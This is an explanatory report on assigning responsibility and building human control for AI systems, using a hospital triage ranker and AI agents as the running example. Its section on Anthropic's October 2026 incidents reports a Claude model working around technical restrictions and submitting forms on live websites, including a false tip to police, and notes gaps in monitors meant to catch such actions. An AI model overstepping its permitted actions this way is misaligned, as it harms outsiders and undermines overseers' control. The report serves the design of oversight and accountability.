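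Finally, a party becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. If the hospital builds a triage tool on a general chat assistant, for example, the hospital itself is the provider. The answer is less clear if the ranking system fails one night and the ward lead pastes the waiting list into the assistant that the hospital licenses for writing letters. CERRE discusses a similar case, in which personnel staff use a general assistant to compare job candidates, and finds it unclear whether the employer has become a provider. The hospital would do better to forbid the practice and keep paper forms ready than to risk a court case over it.

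When the role of provider passes to someone else, the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but must help the new one. The 2026 amendment set out this help in more detail. Where relevant, it includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. But the original provider does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A hospital that ignores such a clause in the assistant's terms of use could therefore take on all of a provider's duties and lose the right to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

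A separate rule covers AI systems that are safety components of products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I. The product manufacturer is the provider of the AI system if the system is sold with the product under the manufacturer's name, or put into service under that name later.

### What suppliers must hand over

A provider that builds a high-risk system on another company's model cannot describe the model's limits without information from that company. Article 25(4) of the AI Act therefore requires the provider and each supplier of a model, tool, service, component or process used in the system to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if their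 models are open-source.

In March 2026, *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that negotiators in the European Parliament wanted to extend the duty to cooperate to developers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. Article 25(4) of the final law expressly names AI models. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* also makes breaches of the duties to cooperate punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. These duties won't apply until the other high-risk rules do, so a hospital buying an AI system now should ask for them in the contract.

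The hospital also needs a contract because the agreement under Article 25(4) is between the model developer and the vendor and gives the hospital no claim on the developer. The nurse receives only the information the vendor passes on, so the hospital should ask to see at least the part of the agreement about known failures.

Assigning responsibility is harder in longer supply chains, where a vendor may rent the model through a cloud company and have no contract with the developer. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, compares bilateral and sequential arrangements for sharing information. In a bilateral arrangement, the vendor collects information from every supplier separately, which fails if the vendor can't identify one of them. In a sequential arrangement, each company gets the information it needs from its own supplier and passes it down the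 chain. Schnurr prefers the sequential arrangement because it follows existing contracts, but concedes that Article 25(4) largely doesn't specify what companies further up the chain owe each other.

Trade secrets can also stop information from passing along the supply chain. Schnurr suggests publishing harmless information, sharing sensitive information under confidentiality agreements, and having an authority or a trusted third party check the most sensitive information, although Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for this last option. The hospital can do without the model's weights, but it needs to know that the model does badly on patients who can't describe their pain. A vendor that withholds this as a trade secret is asking the hospital to take responsibility for something it can't foresee.

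### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that even a complete chain would be enough. The classic argument comes from Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew enough to foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manufacturer fixes how the machine behaves and describes it in a manual. An operator who follows the manual can point to the manufacturer if the machine fails, and an operator who ignores it can't.
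3. A learning machine takes its rules from data and experience, and may go on changing them in use. Neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control what it will do.
4. For some outcomes, therefore, nobody meets the condition, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

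The third premise is the most open to challenge. The hospital's model doesn't learn during use; it changes only when somebody installs a new version. Still, no programmer wrote its rules, and nobody can list all its outputs in advance, so the premise holds for individual rankings. It is much weaker for kinds of error. The vendor can't know that the system will misplace this patient at 7:40 this evening, but it can know that such models sometimes miss rare emergencies that resemble common complaints, and it can measure how often. Most of what people want someone to answer for after an accident is this foreseeable kind of error.

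Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) argue that control does not have to mean steering each outcome. Liu and Xu (2025) explain in *Human-controllable AI* that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for what they do through a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derived two necessary conditions for "meaningful human control" of a machine. The phrase first became prominent in debates about autonomous weapons.

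The first condition, tracking, requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. The ranking should likewise change when a patient's condition worsens, but not because the hospital is about to miss a waiting-time target. The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or interacts with the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of it, and that the system's behaviour and effects can be traced back to that understanding. Someone who supervises an automated car without knowing the traffic rules would lack that understanding.

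This reply is most useful before a purchase, because it shows the hospital what would create a gap in responsibility, and so which product to refuse or which training to buy. It is less useful after a death. The "at least one person" who understands the system could be an engineer at the vendor who is asleep while nobody on the night shift understands it. A ranking that generally responds to medical urgency can also fail in a particular case. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues partly address these problems by also asking for explicit links between what the AI does and people who are aware of their moral responsibility. In the hospital, this means listing those people by name in a table.

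Others think the gap is simply a failure to assign duties. Ulgen, in *A ‘Human-Centric and Lifecycle Approach’ to Legal Responsibility for AI*, points out that people design, develop and deploy every AI system, so existing people and companies can answer for the harm. Ulgen distinguishes historic responsibility, which means finding someone to hold liable after the harm, from prospective responsibility, which means setting duties in advance. Matthias's puzzle arises when people consider only historic responsibility. If the vendor has a duty to test for missed aortas and the hospital has a duty to provide enough staff at the peak, an investigator can check whether each met its duty without having to show that anyone foresaw this particular ranking.

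This seems right for organisations, and it resolves most of the supposed responsibility gaps, but not all. A patient may die even though the vendor tested the system properly, the hospital staffed the shift and the nurse looked carefully. Nobody is then to blame, and Matthias was correct on this point. But this could happen in medicine long before AI, since patients also die under careful doctors. Liability law decides separately whether someone should pay the family anyway.

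### The nearest human takes the blame

When responsibility for part of the supply chain is left unassigned, someone usually gets blamed anyway. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for the failure of a complex automated system tends to fall on the human closest to it, even if that person had little control. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

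In the best-known case, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel and alone in the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It repeatedly reclassified her, each time discarding the history it needed to predict her path. Uber had also disabled the car maker's emergency braking during automated driving and, some months before the crash, had reduced the crew from two people to one.

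Vasquez had been looking at her phone for much of the trip, and the board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

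Vasquez bore some responsibility, because she could foresee that a test car might need her to intervene, and she had a brake. But she could not restore the second operator, switch the emergency braking back on or improve how the software handled pedestrians. Uber could do all of these things, and people had long known that attention drifts during hours of uneventful watching. Only Vasquez was held criminally responsible, not the people who had made safety depend on her reacting in time.

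A triage nurse is in a similar position, but has less time and usually hasn't been distracted by a phone. The hospital's investigation should start at the top of the table and work down, because if it starts by asking why the nurse didn't override the ranking, it will probably stop there.

### Moving responsibility when control moves

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives private motorists immunity from offences that arise from the way a car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, such as speeding or running a red light. During that time, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", someone who is in a position to take control but isn't driving. They must remain fit to take over, and they keep duties unrelated to the driving itself, such as having insurance.

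The authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the car drives. To obtain authorisation, it must show good repute, sound finances and the competence to ensure that the vehicle drives safely and legally. If the car drives badly, the regulator can order corrections, impose fines, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company faces these sanctions instead of a driver's penalties, such as speeding tickets, which makes sense because licence points would have little effect on it. It also commits a crime if it withholds or falsifies certain safety information.

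Control returns to the human through a transition demand, a signal to take over within a set period. The user must be able to perceive the signal and have enough time to respond. The car must keep driving safely during that period and deal safely with a user who doesn't react. The immunity ends when the period does, which gives the handover a definite time that a court can find in the car's records.

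These protections do not yet apply to ordinary motorists. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of it needs detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government announced that pilots of self-driving taxi and bus-like services could begin in spring 2026, and that full implementation would follow in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no private car yet has an authorised self-driving feature, and anyone using today's driver assistance is still legally the driver.

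The Act's most useful idea for a hospital is that there should be no halfway position. Under the Act, a person either has to watch the road and is the driver, or doesn't have to and isn't answerable for the driving. The nurse is in a halfway position, because the system makes the ranking but the nurse must catch its errors at any time, without a signal and while taking someone's blood pressure. A hospital can't grant immunity from the law, but it can write into its procedures what the nurse answers for. The nurse might answer for any danger they noticed, and for every ranking the system flagged for review if they had a stated minimum of time to review it. Management would answer for the unflagged rankings, since it chose to let them through, and would have to arrange spot checks on them. The system would also have to be designed to flag rankings reasonably well.

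### Whether a warning passes responsibility to the user

An easier way for vendors to move responsibility down the chain is to display a warning. The ranking screen might show "AI can make mistakes. Always verify." If that were enough to transfer responsibility, the nurse would be responsible for every error as soon as they logged in.

In June 2026, a German court rejected a version of this defence and held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results, Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability*. Google had argued that users can check the information themselves and generally know not to trust AI output blindly. The court regarded the summaries as Google's own, "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier compares this with a case against Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused. The airline argued that the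 bot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia sided with the customer in 2024.

Schneier thinks the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as a company is responsible for the writers it hires. Otherwise, companies would have another reason to replace staff with software, since they would not be responsible for its mistakes. He estimates that, with errors in about 10% of summaries and over five trillion searches a year, Google would produce some 16,000 wrong summaries a second. This is an upper estimate because it assumes that every search produces a summary, but even a small fraction of that number is far more than users could be expected to catch.

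Schneier acknowledges that the German decision may not stand. It also concerns a company's published statements, not medical software used by trained staff, so a hospital can't simply apply it. But its reasoning exposes a weakness in warnings, which reach only the reader. A patient, for example, doesn't see the vendor's warning. Schneier also mentions Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler who is suing after a Google summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. Telling users to double-check the summary could not have protected him, because he wasn't the one reading it.

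Some warnings shift responsibility to the people who receive them, and should. A nurse can act on a specific warning such as "This version ranks children under two unreliably; assess them yourself", and a nurse who ignores it has failed at a task within their power. But nobody can follow general advice to verify everything during the evening peak, and a vendor familiar with emergency departments knows this. As a rule of thumb, a warning shifts responsibility only to the extent that its recipient has the knowledge, time and authority to follow it.

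### Agents acting across several companies

Everything so far assumes that the hospital can list the links in its supply chain, which is harder when several AI systems use one another's outputs. CERRE describes a hospital with four such systems, each from a different vendor and each properly assessed. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate to advise on the anaesthetic, and the third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The fourth allocates beds, based partly on the third system's output. The first vendor then issues a routine update that makes the risk scores more accurate for elderly patients. Because the scores now mean something slightly different, the ward alarm may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it.

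The vendors may not have made a substantial modification, in which case there is no new provider and no new assessment. The hospital has the power to connect the systems, so by the test used above it should be responsible for the consequences. It needs someone who receives update notices from all four vendors and can require a trial of the whole pathway before an update goes live. The vendors must give notice early enough for that trial. CERRE finds little in the AI Act about how companies in the chain should notify each other of changes, so the hospital has to put this in its contracts.

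AI agents, which plan their own steps and act through other software, add links to the supply chain while they run. An agent asked to shorten waiting times might query a search engine, call a scheduling service and pass part of the job to another company's agent within a minute. Schnurr points out that the operator of such an outside service may not know that it is now part of a high-risk system, and that the provider can hardly sign a written agreement with a company its agent has only just found. Even when these services are free to use, most are not open source, so the exemption doesn't cover them.

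Schnurr would limit the duties under Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. This is fair to a weather service that never agreed to be part of triage. It also suits large suppliers, and Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which both 2026 papers appeared. Under this limit, no one is responsible for the agent's use of unknown services unless the provider accepts that responsibility. The simplest way for the provider to do so is to let the agent call only services on an approved list, each covered by an agreement. This makes the agent less resourceful, but the tradeoff is worthwhile in an emergency department.

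An agent can also take on a high-risk task that nobody gave it. Suppose the hospital connects a general-purpose agent to its records to tidy up appointments, and the agent begins to reorder the emergency queue because this shortens the average wait. CERRE considers the rule on changed purposes in Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to this case, because the new purpose emerges from the system's behaviour rather than from a decision to deploy it for triage. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification extend the high-risk category to connected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. This would establish that the agent is doing regulated work, but not who its provider is.

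An earlier paper by CERRE (2025) notes that agentic AI fits neither of the Act's main categories well and shifts much of the risk to choices about deployment. For the hospital, the most important of these choices is which permissions to give the agent. The agent could reorder the queue only because somebody gave it write access as well as read access. That person could have foreseen the danger and prevented it with one setting. So the table needs a row for every agent, stating which systems it may read, which it may change, which outside services it may call, and who approved each permission.

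## Building the means to intervene, stop and recover

Once the hospital has recorded who may change, halt or restart the ranking, the vendor has to build the controls those people will use. The four main kinds let a person approve each action before it takes effect, override a single result, limit what the system may do, or stop it altogether.

### Four kinds of intervention

| Intervention | Speed | Workload | Reversibility |
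|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The queue moves only as fast as the nurse | High all the time | A bad ranking never takes effect, but patients lose the time spent waiting for approval |
| Overriding a result | Immediate, once somebody has spotted the error | Little to carry out, much to keep watching | Restores the patient's place, but not the minutes already lost |
| Limiting the system | Immediate, with nobody present | Mostly beforehand, in setting and testing the limits | Prevents the errors that somebody foresaw |
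| Stopping the system | Seconds for the software, longer for the department | Rare but heavy | Prevents further errors; earlier ones need separate correction |

Approval suits actions that are rare, serious and hard to undo, such as deleting a patient from the queue because the system has marked them as gone. It suits ordinary rankings less well, because there are many to approve and each must wait until the nurse is free. If the nurse talks to a distressed relative for six minutes at the peak, two new patients go unranked during that time.

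An override keeps the queue moving and has no drawback when the ranking is right, but somebody has to notice the error first, and the correction has to last. Liu and Xu point out that human control fails if the software can overrule a person's adjustment. A ranking system can do this without anyone planning it. For example, a nurse moves a patient up, another patient arrives, and the system recalculates the whole list and drops the first patient back down. The vendor should make a manual placement stay in force until a person removes it.

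Limits on what a system can do apply at any hour. For example, the vendor could prevent the system from placing anyone with chest pain and low blood pressure in the lower half of the queue. This protects those patients even if the nurse is busy, but it doesn't help a patient whose torn aorta is recorded on the form as back pain. The limit is also impossible to meet when more than half of the waiting patients fit the description, so somebody has to decide in advance what happens then.

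Stopping the system is the right choice when the nurse no longer trusts the whole list, perhaps because the system has ranked three patients in a row wrongly. Correcting individual rankings would then take longer than working on paper, and the nurse couldn't know which other rankings to trust. The drawback of stopping is that the department also loses the system's correct rankings.

Liu and Xu would divide authority by risk. AI could handle routine data entry alone, would need supervision for moderately risky tasks, and would only support a human decision in high-risk ones. Applied strictly, this would require a human to approve every triage ranking. But thirty seconds is too short for a careful decision, so the hospital would do better to combine the four controls: limits against known dangers, approval for the few irreversible actions, an override for every patient, and a way to stop the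 system when the list itself is in doubt.

### Handing over control

ISO/IEC define a transfer of control as a change of controller, in which one party releases a set of control points and another takes them over. A control point is a part of the interface where someone can apply control, such as a switch or a software function. The nurse needs only the reordering command to move one patient, but also needs the halt command and control of what goes to the doctors' tablets to take over the whole queue.

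The nurse first has to observe the system's state, since anyone who takes over without knowing it may repeat the system's mistake. ISO/IEC list three ways to do this. The nurse can ask the system for a value, for example by opening a status page; receive a signal from it, such as an alarm; or watch how it behaves, for example by noticing that the list hasn't changed although two people have just walked in. Watching its behaviour still works when the software can no longer report its own state.

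Next, either the system or the human requests a transfer of control. In a technical report on automated driving, ISO (2020) models these two cases separately. The same division is useful in triage. If the feed of vital signs breaks off, the software must prompt the nurse to take over and behave safely until the nurse responds. If the nurse wants to take over, the software should hand over control at once. An "Are you sure?" prompt may be tolerable, but the software should not require a written explanation.

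During a transfer of control, one side releases the control points and the other takes them. ISO/IEC note that this does not yet apply any control, because receiving the controls and using them are separate events. The release and the takeover must be coordinated. If the software lets go before the nurse has taken over, nobody is deciding the order of the patients. If the nurse starts reordering before the software has let go, both can change the same list, and the doctors see whichever change came last.

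ISO/IEC say that taking over can include a confirmation, and the hospital should require one. The desk screen and the tablets could show "Manual control since 19:42" with the nurse's name. Without a confirmation, a nurse who presses the button and sees nothing happen will probably press it again, which may hand control straight back to the system.

ISO/IEC define the cost of control to include the resources used and any effects on the surroundings. To take over, the nurse might spend a minute at the screen and then have to put fifteen people in order by hand, while nobody takes blood pressures. A vendor who demonstrates the takeover with an empty waiting room leaves out nearly all of this cost.

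Each list should carry a number or time so that the doctors can discard the older one, which reduces the uncertainty about which rankings have already gone out. The switch to manual control may also fail altogether. In that case, ISO/IEC expect the system to return to its original state, from which it can try again or carry on. The nurse has to be able to see that this has happened, or they will believe the queue is under manual control when it isn't.

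An out-of-control state, as ISO/IEC call it, is even worse. The system can't receive or carry out instructions, for instance because a connection has failed, and a stop button that sends its command over that connection won't work. The hospital needs a second way to cut off the ranking that doesn't depend on the ranking software, such as a switch that disconnects the tablets from it.

### The time budget

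These steps give control only if they are finished before the harm occurs. Suppose that harm follows a wrong ranking after 10 minutes. The alert takes 3 minutes to appear, the nurse takes 2 to notice it, 2 to understand what is wrong and 1 to act:

3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8 minutes

That leaves 2 minutes to spare. Now suppose the hospital asks the same nurse to watch four screens, so that noticing the alert takes 5 minutes:

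3 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 11 minutes

If a correction comes a minute too late, control is only nominal, even if the same software's override works perfectly in every demonstration.

The calculation also gives the hospital a staffing limit. If the other times stay the same, the nurse must notice the alert in less than 4 minutes, so the nurse cannot have duties that regularly take them away from the screen for longer. The hospital should base its planning on slow cases rather than averages, because a nurse who usually notices within 2 minutes but takes 5 minutes one time in ten will be too late for one wrong ranking in ten.

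Time can be saved at each step. If the vendor cuts the alert step from 3 minutes to 1, even the nurse with four screens finishes in 9 minutes. An alert that reads "blood pressure missing, patient 14" takes less time to understand than "data error". A second nurse at peak times shortens the time it takes to notice an alert. Asking the existing nurse to be more vigilant costs nothing but probably achieves almost nothing. ISO lists drivers' knowledge, experience, trust, sitting position and other activities among the influences on how well they take over. A nurse taking a patient's blood pressure, like a driver who has turned round to the back seat, is not ready to take over immediately.

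Sometimes no arrangement of people can intervene in time. If harm followed after four minutes, the alert alone would take three of them, so the system would have to be made safe without waiting for the nurse.

### Why stopping needs a fallback state

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm through "the timely reactions of the driver", and grades it from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that this definition can't apply directly to a vehicle without a driver. They propose extending it to cover the system's own fallback capability. Several of them work for Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary with a commercial interest in the outcome, but the gap in the definition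 is clear.

Germany's Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*) has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas since 2021. Section 1d defines a minimal-risk condition, which the vehicle enters automatically or when the technical supervisor triggers it, to keep its occupants and everyone else as safe as possible in the traffic situation. Under section 1e, the vehicle must enter this condition without help when it reaches the limits of its system or operating area, or when a technical fault impairs its driving. It then stops in the safest place it can and switches on its hazard lights. It must also enter this condition if it loses the radio link to the supervisor.

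The technical supervisor is a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle at any time and approve manoeuvres. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it puts itself into the minimal-risk condition, proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to decide whether to approve it. If a manoeuvre set by the supervisor would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and go into the minimal-risk condition.

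Section 1f turns these powers into duties. The supervisor must assess a proposed manoeuvre when the vehicle signals one, and deactivate the driving function without delay when the vehicle indicates that this is necessary. They must also evaluate the vehicle's reports on its own condition, and contact the occupants at once when it enters the minimal-risk condition. The vehicle first makes itself as safe as it can, so the supervisor doesn't have to react within seconds to keep people safe. This removes most of the time pressure, and a hospital can copy the approach by having the ranking halt itself when its data fail.

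A parked vehicle is usually fairly safe, but a hospital can't simply stop, because its emergency department keeps receiving patients. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes the kind of shutdown people generally want as one that safely hands the situation over to humans or other AI systems, and notes that doctors use the word "handoff" in a similar sense. The hospital's fallback state therefore has to include a way to continue the work.

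The last triage list on the screen soon goes out of date. If a new patient arrives every three minutes, five people are missing from it after a quarter of an hour, and some of those on it will have got worse. Staff have to start using the printed forms immediately, first for the new arrivals and then to reassess everyone on the old list. They need the forms within reach, someone free to fill them in, and recent practice. A nurse who has triaged from a screen for three years may be slow on paper, and unless the department holds drills, it will find this out only when it has to switch.

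### Limits on AI agents

An AI agent can do damage in more places than a ranking system can. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives detailed guidance on this. IMDA revised it in May after comments from more than sixty companies. The framework separates an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, which is how freely it can decide how to reach a goal. The hospital could let its appointments agent plan freely as long as the agent can change only the appointments calendar.

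IMDA recommends giving an agent only the access its task needs, for a limited time, and never more access than the person authorising it has. It also prefers limits enforced by software to instructions in a prompt, because an agent may fail to follow instructions. For the appointments agent, that means withholding write access to the emergency queue.

Spending limits work in the same way. In a case study from the framework, the human resources director of Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, issues a new authorisation before each monthly run of its payroll agent. The authorisation specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total, and secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The total matters because an agent limited only to €100 per payment could spend €4,950 by ordering supplies fifty times at €99.

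In another case study, the software company Dayos scored each type of internal IT request for severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human oversight to decide how much its AI agent could do. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, are mild and reversible, and the agent handles them without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

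The scheme is sensible, though Dayos is describing its own product and is generous about what counts as reversible. It puts access requests in the lowest tier and audits a sample of that tier every two weeks. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but by then someone may have spent thirteen days reading files they should never have seen. An action is reversible only if somebody notices the mistake before its consequences spread. In a hospital, an agent can rebook a cancelled appointment, but the patient may already have taken the day off work for it.

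The hospital should first remove any permissions the agent doesn't need and then require approval only for the actions that remain, because too many requests would bring back the problem of the nurse who confirms everything. IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes decisions, for irreversible steps such as payments, deletions and messages, and for unusual behaviour. Requests should be short and make the risk clear. Tencent's coding agent, for instance, explains complicated commands in plain language, and can ask again when a command resembling an approved one looks suspicious.

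If nobody is available to approve an action, IMDA would have the system refuse it by default. This suits an agent that sends letters or pays invoices, but it would be dangerous for one that calls the surgeon on duty, because a patient can die if the call isn't made. The hospital has to choose the default separately for each action, and a person needs another way to get the task done when refusal is unsafe.

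Stopping an agent halfway through a job can leave some actions unfinished. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interrupting an agent, which pauses or stops it, from taking over its task. It also raises the question of what should happen to actions already in progress. The agent might abort them, finish the current step, or leave them for someone to roll back. Suppose the appointments agent is moving forty patients to new dates and a clerk stops it after seventeen. If it cancels each old appointment before booking the new one, the eighteenth patient may be left with no appointment. The vendor can prevent this by joining the two steps so that either both happen or neither does, and the clerk can use a log of the seventeen completed changes to see where to resume.

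### Anthropic's incidents of October 2026

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The company reports that Claude got round technical restrictions and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. US government agencies ran some of the websites involved. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact in the cases found so far to be minimal.

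According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had given a Claude model the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. The police didn't know about this until Anthropic called them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* dates that call to 7 October, so it took 81 days to detect and report the false tip.

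The tip never reached the police because the website's records had marked it as spam, so no investigator followed it up. That was due more to luck, or at least to somebody else's filter, than to Anthropic's controls. The task asked the model to act on live websites, apparently with nothing that reliably stopped a form from being submitted. Fortune reports that in another case the model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it can't complete its task as given. An instruction to stop is weak protection against that, and a browser that can't submit forms without approval would be much stronger.

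Anthropic has since used both kinds of remedy. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company is changing the model's training to make such behaviour less likely and has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting access is more dependable, but evaluators will learn less about how a model behaves on the live web.

The case also shows that monitors need to cover permitted actions that affect outsiders, such as submitting, sending, paying and deleting. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, written after earlier incidents, describes an automatic monitor that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment or for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. That is the right sequence, but a monitor with this purpose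 could easily miss a model that fills in a form on a site it has permission to visit.

Someone also needs to be responsible for the response. For the hospital's appointments agent, somebody should read a daily list of everything it has sent outside the building, and somebody should be assigned to tell the people affected. Staff can correct a wrong letter with a telephone call if they find it the next morning, but after 81 days the patient may have missed an operation.

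### Deadlines for reporting an incident

The law sets some deadlines of its own, for different companies and different events.

| Law | Who reports | What | Latest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days in general; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
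| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |

If the patient with the torn aorta dies, European rules require the vendor to report the death as soon as it establishes or suspects that the system caused it, and within 10 days at the latest. The vendor can send an incomplete report first and the rest later. The 10 days can start when the hospital becomes aware of the incident, so if the hospital waits four days to tell the vendor, the vendor may have only six left. Article 26 requires the hospital to inform the vendor immediately, which a sensible contract would define as the same day. If the system is also a medical device,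 the vendor reports the death under the medical-device rules, which also allow 10 days.

The American laws apply to the company that developed the underlying model, not to the vendor or the hospital, and they concern much more serious events than a misplaced patient. California's definition includes deaths or injuries from loss of control of a frontier model, and harm from catastrophic risks. A false tip in a spam folder almost certainly falls outside it, so a legal deadline would not have brought the Philadelphia case to light any sooner. Hospitals and vendors need their own, shorter deadlines for incidents that harm nobody, because they can learn from these incidents before anyone is hurt.

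### When to restart

Stopping a ranking system slows the department down and puts staff under pressure to switch it back on. The hospital should therefore write down in advance the conditions for restarting it, which should depend on why it was stopped.

After a simple technical failure, such as a broken feed of vital signs, the ward lead can decide within minutes whether to restart the system. Before the restart, the feed must be working again, the time on the list must be updating, and someone must have entered the patients who arrived while staff were using paper. If no one has entered these patients, the list will look complete without them.

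A suspected error in the ranking itself needs a decision by hospital management, because the ward can't tell whether the fault is still there. Staff should first reassess everyone still waiting who was ranked by the faulty version. The vendor then has to find the cause, correct it, and test the corrected version on the case that went wrong and on similar ones. If nobody can find the cause, the hospital could restart the system but exclude the affected group from the automatic ranking, for instance by sending every patient with back pain straight to the nurse. That is defensible only if the evidence shows that the fault is confined to that group.

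Repairs can also destroy evidence. Under Article 73, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The vendor should keep a copy of the version that failed, with its settings and logs, and repair a different copy. If an authority has ordered the stop, the hospital also needs to know that the order no longer applies.

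The restart is also a handover, from the nurse to the software, and it needs the same confirmation on every screen. For the first few shifts, the nurse should confirm each new ranking before it takes effect, so that if the old error returns, the nurse will see it before it affects a patient. This is too much work to keep up permanently, but an extra nurse can manage it for a few days.

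## Giving the people in control explanations they can use

The nurse who confirms rankings after a restart needs some idea of why the list is ordered as it is. The managers who read the incident reports, the patient who waited too long and the investigator who comes afterwards need this too. A vendor may offer them all the same explanation screen, but each has a different decision to make.

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, argue that a useful explanation answers at least one of three questions: what the main factors in a decision were, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases led to different decisions. These questions concern individual decisions, but the hospital also needs to know how the system behaves over thousands of patients and where it performs poorly.

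| Who | Must decide | Explanation that helps | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Whether to distrust this ranking | Known limits, confidence, the inputs used | "Blood pressure missing. Unreliable under age 2." |
| Management | Whether errors form a pattern | Overall behaviour | Missed emergencies each month, by age and complaint |
| Patient | Whether to object | Main factors, and what would have changed the result | "The form said back pain. With 'sudden tearing pain' you would have been next." |
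| Investigator | What happened | Reasons for one result, checked by experiment | The same case, run again with one entry changed |

A confidence figure helps the nurse only if it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten rankings marked "90% sure" are right. The vendor can check this on past cases. Suppose the system marks 20 of the day's 200 patients as uncertain, and the nurse spends half of the 100 review minutes on them. Each gets two and a half minutes, and the other 180 get about 17 seconds each. This split works well if the uncertain cases contain most of the errors. But the system can give a wrong ranking a high confidence figure, so the torn aorta may not be among the uncertain cases. The screen therefore has to show separately which kinds of cases the system is known to get wrong.

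Management can't find a pattern by reading explanations one at a time. If three toddlers are misplaced and each case has a plausible explanation, the errors look unrelated. Raw counts can mislead too. Suppose the department sees 6,000 patients a month, 300 of them toddlers, and the system misplaces 8% of toddlers and 2% of everyone else. The monthly list then contains 24 toddlers and 114 other patients, and management has to compare error rates to see that the system does worse with toddlers.

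The investigator should run the case several times on the preserved version, because some models give different answers to the same input. These runs don't settle whether a court will accept the logs as evidence.

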